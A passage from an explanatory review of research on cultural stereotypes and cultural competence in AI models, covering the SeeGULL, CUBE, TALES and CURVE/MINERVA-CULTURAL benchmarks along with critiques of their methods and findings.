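All the annotators lived in the United States, so the figure for "poor" reflects what people there think poverty looks like. The study covers a single model that is now badly out of date. Jha and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly but left testing that for later work. In their view, whether a model should show a stereotypical trait depends on how people use the image and what harm it might do.

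### Later criticism and successors

The way researchers ask about stereotypes also affects the answers. In *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (2024), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi compared several ways of collecting stereotypes about ten occupations. Farmers came last for assertiveness when people used a rating scale, but second when the same people described each group in their own words. ChatGPT tended to give negative answers when the researchers asked it for "stereotypes", so they added a question about "beliefs". The examples in SeeGULL's prompts and in the Indian survey may well have influenced the answers in a similar way.

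In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025), Dave's co-authors Davani, Dev and colleagues pointed out that recording a stereotype only as a pair of group and trait leaves out who holds it, where and when. They proposed recording those details too. They also repeated a 2021 criticism by Su Lin Blodgett and others that many benchmarks lack a sound definition of a stereotype, and wrote that researchers still had no effective way to decide which collection method suits which situation. The argument for using both methods is sensible, but nobody has worked out how best to combine them.

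Other researchers continue to pair people with language models to build stereotype datasets, as in *Scalable and Culturally Specific Stereotype Dataset Construction via Human-LLM Collaboration* (Ma, Guerrerio and Vosoughi, 2025). The closest successor is *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in the Findings of EACL. Prabhakaran and Dev are among its eight authors, but Dave is not.

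They adapted SeeGULL's method for collecting stereotypes to collect foods, clothes, festivals and other cultural items from 29 countries. A language model proposed items that were missing from the Wikidata database, and local annotators checked the 30 percent that were least popular in web searches, where the team expected most of the errors. People in nine countries, including India, then contributed items of their own. The project combined these two methods in one dataset, while the 2023 papers had used them for separate datasets.

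## Checking images, stories and videos for cultural errors

Since 2024 Dave has also worked on cultural competence, meaning how accurately an AI system represents a culture's objects, customs and people, and with how much variety. A model that avoids every stereotype in SeeGULL and SPICE could still draw the wrong temple or describe a wedding that no Indian family would recognise. Three studies cover images, stories and videos, and all of them rely on people from the places concerned, either to mark a model's mistakes or to write questions for it to answer.

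### Images of dishes, landmarks and clothes

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, a benchmark for text-to-image models that covers food, landmarks and art (including clothing and dance) in Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. Dave was the last author, and Bhattacharyya was also on the team. The NeurIPS 2024 version lists Dave at Google Research. A January 2025 revision lists her at Google DeepMind, ten months before TALES did.

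To collect cultural objects, the team used a program that started from a few general entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and followed links to more specific ones. For example, it followed a link from "dish" to biryani, which it saved because Wikidata lists India as its country. Wikidata lists no country for bread, so the program went on to kinds of bread and found filone, which is Italian. This produced about 500,000 entries. GPT-4 Turbo then removed those that did not belong and added popular ones that were missing, which left about 300,000.

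To test accuracy, the team chose 1,000 well-known objects, judging popularity by the number of Google search results in each country. Two models, Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, drew each object. Three annotators from the object's country then rated each picture from 1 to 5, once for how well it matched the object and once for how realistic it looked. One picture of sushi, for example, got 5 for matching but 1 for realism because the fish looked like plastic.

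Imagen 2 averaged 1.9 for matching on Brazilian food and 4.0 on French landmarks. Kannen and colleagues reported lower scores for the global South, naming Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. But India had the third-highest average across food, landmarks and art with both models, behind France and the United States, while Japan scored about as low as Brazil and Nigeria.

The team acknowledged that annotators in different countries may also use the scale differently. Imagen 2's pictures of American food scored 2.2 for realism and its pictures of Brazilian food scored 4.4, a gap that seems too large to come from the images alone.

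Prompts such as "Image of Jagannath Temple from India" also name the country, which probably helps the models. *CultureScore* (2026), a later test of three video generators, reports that such models rely heavily on place names to produce cultural detail. If image models do too, CUBE overstates how well they would do for a user who names only the temple.

### Scoring variety

CUBE's other test measures how varied a model's images are when a prompt, such as "tourist landmarks", names no country. A model that always responds with European monuments shows users little of the world. The team scored sets of eight images with a version of the Vendi Score, a measure that Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score*. Adji Bousso Dieng, a computer scientist at Princeton, also co-wrote the CUBE paper.

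The Vendi Score estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. For *n* images, it starts from an *n*-by-*n* matrix in which each entry is the similarity of two images, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Dividing every entry by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. They therefore behave like the shares of different species in a population, and the score is the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

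Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If four images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If the four have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is ¼, the entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. Three identical images and one completely different image score about 1.75, which is less than 2 because there are more images of one kind than the other.

Kannen and colleagues changed the measure of similarity. Their program matches each image to the closest object in the collection, then checks whether two objects are the same or share a country or continent. A comparison of colours and shapes, by contrast, might treat two pictures of the Eiffel Tower as different because one shows it at night. The team also divided the score by the number of images, so that the maximum is 1, and multiplied it by the images' average quality, as rated by a separate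 program trained on 790,000 human preferences.

None of the four models the team tested scored above 0.24 on the combined measure. Low quality ratings, which averaged between 0.21 and 0.34, account for much of this, though the team took it as a sign of poor variety. With quality at 0.34, even a set with no repetition would score only 0.34.

The variety scores are more informative without the quality ratings. For landmarks, Imagen 2 scored 0.17 by continent. For a set of eight images, that is equivalent to about 1.4 continents, and the lowest possible result is one.

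The matching program may fail to recognise less famous objects. *CuRe* (2025), a later image benchmark, reports automatic scores that agree much better with human judgments. Measuring variety by country is also a problem, because it would count dishes from eight Indian states as eight copies of the same thing. The team acknowledged that few countries have a single culture.

### Stories set in Indian towns

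*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) studied India in much finer detail, down to the town or village. Kirti Bhagat of the Indian Institute of Science and Shaily Bhatt, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work together. The last author, Danish Pruthi, also of the institute, had found with two colleagues in 2023 that image models tend to default to the United States or India when a prompt names no country. Dave took no part in the experiments with Meta's Llama models.

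The researchers first asked 24 people to read stories that GPT-4 had set in their regions and to mark whatever seemed wrong, then sorted the comments into seven types of error.

| Type of error | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A family cooks khakhra fresh for breakfast, though it is usually a ready-to-eat snack |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding |
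| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee, "a staple in every South Indian household", wakes the hero |
| Oversimplification | Wedding floor art in Kolkata goes by the general name *rangoli* instead of the local *alpana* |
| Factual error | A desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title *Phuphaji*, which means an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

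All 24 readers came from one academic institution, their average age was about 24, and they read only English stories. Older readers, or readers of other languages, might have noticed other kinds of error.

For the main study, the team hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras. Six models generated the stories, in English and 13 Indian languages, from prompts such as a visit to a local market. Each annotator read five stories set in a place they knew well, for a total of 540. The annotators marked 2,925 errors, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88 percent of the stories.

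The paper's abstract calls these "cultural inaccuracies", but the 88 percent includes every type of error in the table, even spelling mistakes. Cultural inaccuracies in the narrow sense averaged 0.8 per story in English and 0.4 in the languages with the least training text, such as Telugu and Marathi, where the stories contained fewer cultural details that could be wrong. The total number of errors was more than three times as high in those languages as in English, largely because the models wrote poorly in them.

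A model can avoid errors by including fewer cultural details in its stories. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, 3.5, but also included the fewest cultural details, about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 3.9 errors per story while including about 87 details, and its stories were rated the most relatable. Location made a small difference too, with stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people having about one more error than those set in cities of over a million.

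Each story had only one annotator because few of the team's annotators knew the same small town, so the researchers could not measure how often annotators agreed. They also did not include stories by human writers for comparison. A novelist from Delhi would probably make mistakes about a village in Odisha too, so it is hard to say how bad 88 percent is.

### Do the models know better?

To test whether the errors came from a lack of knowledge, the researchers turned them into quiz questions. One story had put the statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground in Manipur, when it is at the Khongjom War Memorial, so one question was where in the state the statue is. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them and corrected or discarded the bad ones, leaving 1,683. The six models averaged 76.9 percent on the English questions and 59.8 percent on those in Indian languages.

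Bhagat and colleagues concluded that most of the errors occurred because the models failed to use knowledge they had. The team also scored each model on questions drawn only from its own stories. This check matters because a model might do well on questions about other models' mistakes and badly on questions about its own. The averages barely changed, at about 76 percent in English and 60 percent in Indian languages, so in English a model could usually answer a question about something it had got wrong in a story.

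The conclusion is weaker for Indian languages, where models answered two in five questions incorrectly. Aya, a model designed to be multilingual and multicultural, correctly answered only 36.5 percent of the questions based on its own errors in those languages, so a lack of knowledge could explain most of those errors.

The format of the questions also favours English. About 43 percent of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, compared with 28 percent of those in other languages. Guessing would earn at most about a fifth of the marks in English, so it cannot explain the high scores, but it may explain some of the gap between languages.

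A direct question also contains a hint. One item asks which of three Odia dishes people do not usually serve at weddings, which reveals that one of them is out of place. A request for a story gives no such hint. The quiz shows that models can often retrieve a fact when asked, which is weaker knowledge than a local writer has.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, reached a different conclusion about Southeast Asia. They asked 17 models whether one sentence followed from another when the answer depended on local culture, and attributed most failures to missing knowledge. But prompts that drew attention to culture improved the results. If those prompts supplied no new facts, the models must already have had some of the knowledge.

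### Questions about long videos

*CURVE* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand videos from different cultures. Dave was last author of the paper, which was presented at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In the current preprint, the benchmark is named *MINERVA-CULTURAL*, after *MINERVA*, a general video benchmark by Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025). Arsha Nagrani, Cordelia Schmid and Tobias Weyand of Google DeepMind worked on both. Dinesh Tewari, another co-author of *CURVE*, had worked with Dave on the SPICE survey and helped to organise the ratings for CUBE.

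The benchmark has 2,400 questions about 540 YouTube videos from 18 locales, each a combination of a language and a country. The videos last from a minute to over an hour and cover subjects such as sports, festivals, rituals and cooking. Local experts wrote the questions, answers and reasoning in the language of the video, without using language models.

One question is about kabaddi, an Indian team sport in which players raid the other side's half. To answer it, a viewer has to count the raids that scored nothing between a player's injury and the first time a team asked for a review. There were five. The guidelines ruled out a question about the order of events at the festival of Holi, because anyone who knows the festival could answer it without watching the video.

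The team tested seven models and also recruited people from each locale, who could search the web but not use a language model. These are the scores of the two best models in some of the locales, in percent:

| Locale | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, South Korea | 64 | 56 | 92 |
| English, United Kingdom | 54 | 50 | 95 |
| English, India | 48 | 45 | 95 |
| Hindi, India | 42 | 39 | 98 |
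| Marathi, India | 39 | 36 | 97 |
| Russian, Russia | 36 | 34 | 97 |
| Tamil, India | 32 | 26 | 95 |
| Telugu, India | 28 | 24 | 93 |
| All 18 locales | 45 | 42 | 95 |

Singh and colleagues suggested that models do worse in languages and cultures that are rare in their training data. That is probably part of the explanation, but Russian is common on the internet, and scores for Russian were lower than for Hindi and Marathi. Each locale also has its own videos and questions, so some sets may be harder for models. Human scores are close to the maximum in every locale, so they don't show whether this is the case.

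These models date from 2025, and no newer model seems to have a published score on the benchmark. On *DataVista* (2026), a test of videos that present data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.5 percent with full video and sound, while people scored 91.7 percent. *DataVista* has no cultural focus, so its scores are not comparable with those above, but today's best models would very likely score higher than 45 percent on the earlier benchmark.

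### Tracing an error to its source

A wrong answer does not show where the reasoning failed, so the team had a language model convert each expert's written reasoning into a graph of the evidence needed to answer the question. Each graph has five pieces of evidence on average, with arrows from each piece to those that depend on it. For the kabaddi question, the pieces might include the time of the injury, the time of the review and each scoreless raid in between.

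Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the tested model's reasoning with the graph. If a piece of evidence is missing, Gemini stops following that path, labels the cause and writes a hint containing the correct evidence. The tested model tries again with the hint, and the process repeats until the model has found or been given every piece. If a model had mistimed the injury, for example, the hint would give the right time, and the next attempt would show whether the model could count the raids. About 22 percent of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's own answers were found only after the first round.

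The team applied this to completely wrong answers from six locales, 490 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 524 by GPT-5. They attributed about 75 percent of the failures to "cultural visual perception", which covers focusing on the wrong part of the video, missing something in it, detecting something that isn't there, and getting a detail such as a colour wrong. They attributed the rest to faulty reasoning or gaps in knowledge.

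There is better evidence that these mistakes are visual than that they are cultural. GPT-5's most common mistake was looking at the wrong moment, which can happen with any video. Nagrani and colleagues had already found in the original MINERVA, which has no cultural focus, that most failures involved timing, with visual perception the next most common problem.

Culture or language seems to affect one kind of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked in the right place but missed what was there 67 times per 100 questions in Tamil, compared with 25 in British English. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate cultural failures from general ones.

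### A Google model as judge

Because the questions are open-ended, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the answers. Its marks might have been biased towards other Google models, so the team had GPT-5-mini and Qwen-3 mark Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score was 45.1 when marked by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45.0 by GPT-5-mini and 44.7 by Qwen-3. Human markers agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.6 percent of the time on answers in British English and Tamil.

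These checks make it unlikely that the judge inflated Gemini's score. The team did not report a similar check of GPT-5's answers, so the judge could have scored them too low without the team noticing. Such an error could affect the three-point difference between the two models but not the 50-point gap between them and people.

The error labels are less reliable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled both its own mistakes and GPT-5's. The team ran each labelling three times and used the majority label. People then checked the labels for 60 questions and agreed with 88.5 percent of them. That agreement is high enough to trust that perception errors were the largest group, but 60 questions is a small sample for concluding that Gemini made about 7 percent fewer of them than GPT-5.

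### Unused knowledge or poor eyesight

Bhagat and colleagues attribute most errors in stories to models not using knowledge they have, while Singh and colleagues attribute most errors about videos to perception. Neither test could easily have produced the other's result. Writing a story requires no visual perception, and the video guidelines told experts to ask mainly about what is visible and to avoid questions that general knowledge could answer, so gaps in knowledge were bound to cause few of the errors about videos.

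Knowledge and perception are also hard to separate. In TALES, one reader objected to a wedding guest wearing a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. A model might have learned this rule from text and still be unable to recognize a mundavalya on screen. If it then failed to identify the groom in a video, this would count as a perception error, even though the model lacks knowledge of what the ornament looks like.

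*Cultural Moment Benchmark* (2026) tests separately whether models can choose a cultural concept's name based on a description, recognise the concept among four video clips, and find when it occurs in another video. It covers 306 concepts from seven Southeast Asian countries. Getting the name right helped only three of the six models recognise the concept. Even the strongest model scored below 30 percent when all three answers had to be correct.

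The remedies will probably differ too. A model writing in English could turn each cultural detail in its draft into a question and correct the details it got wrong, though TALES did not test this. The method would help less in Telugu, where the model more often lacks the answer. For video, web search helped only a little, raising GPT-5's score on MINERVA-CULTURAL from 42.2 to 44.8 percent. Training on more pictures and video from these cultures seems more promising, but neither study tested that.
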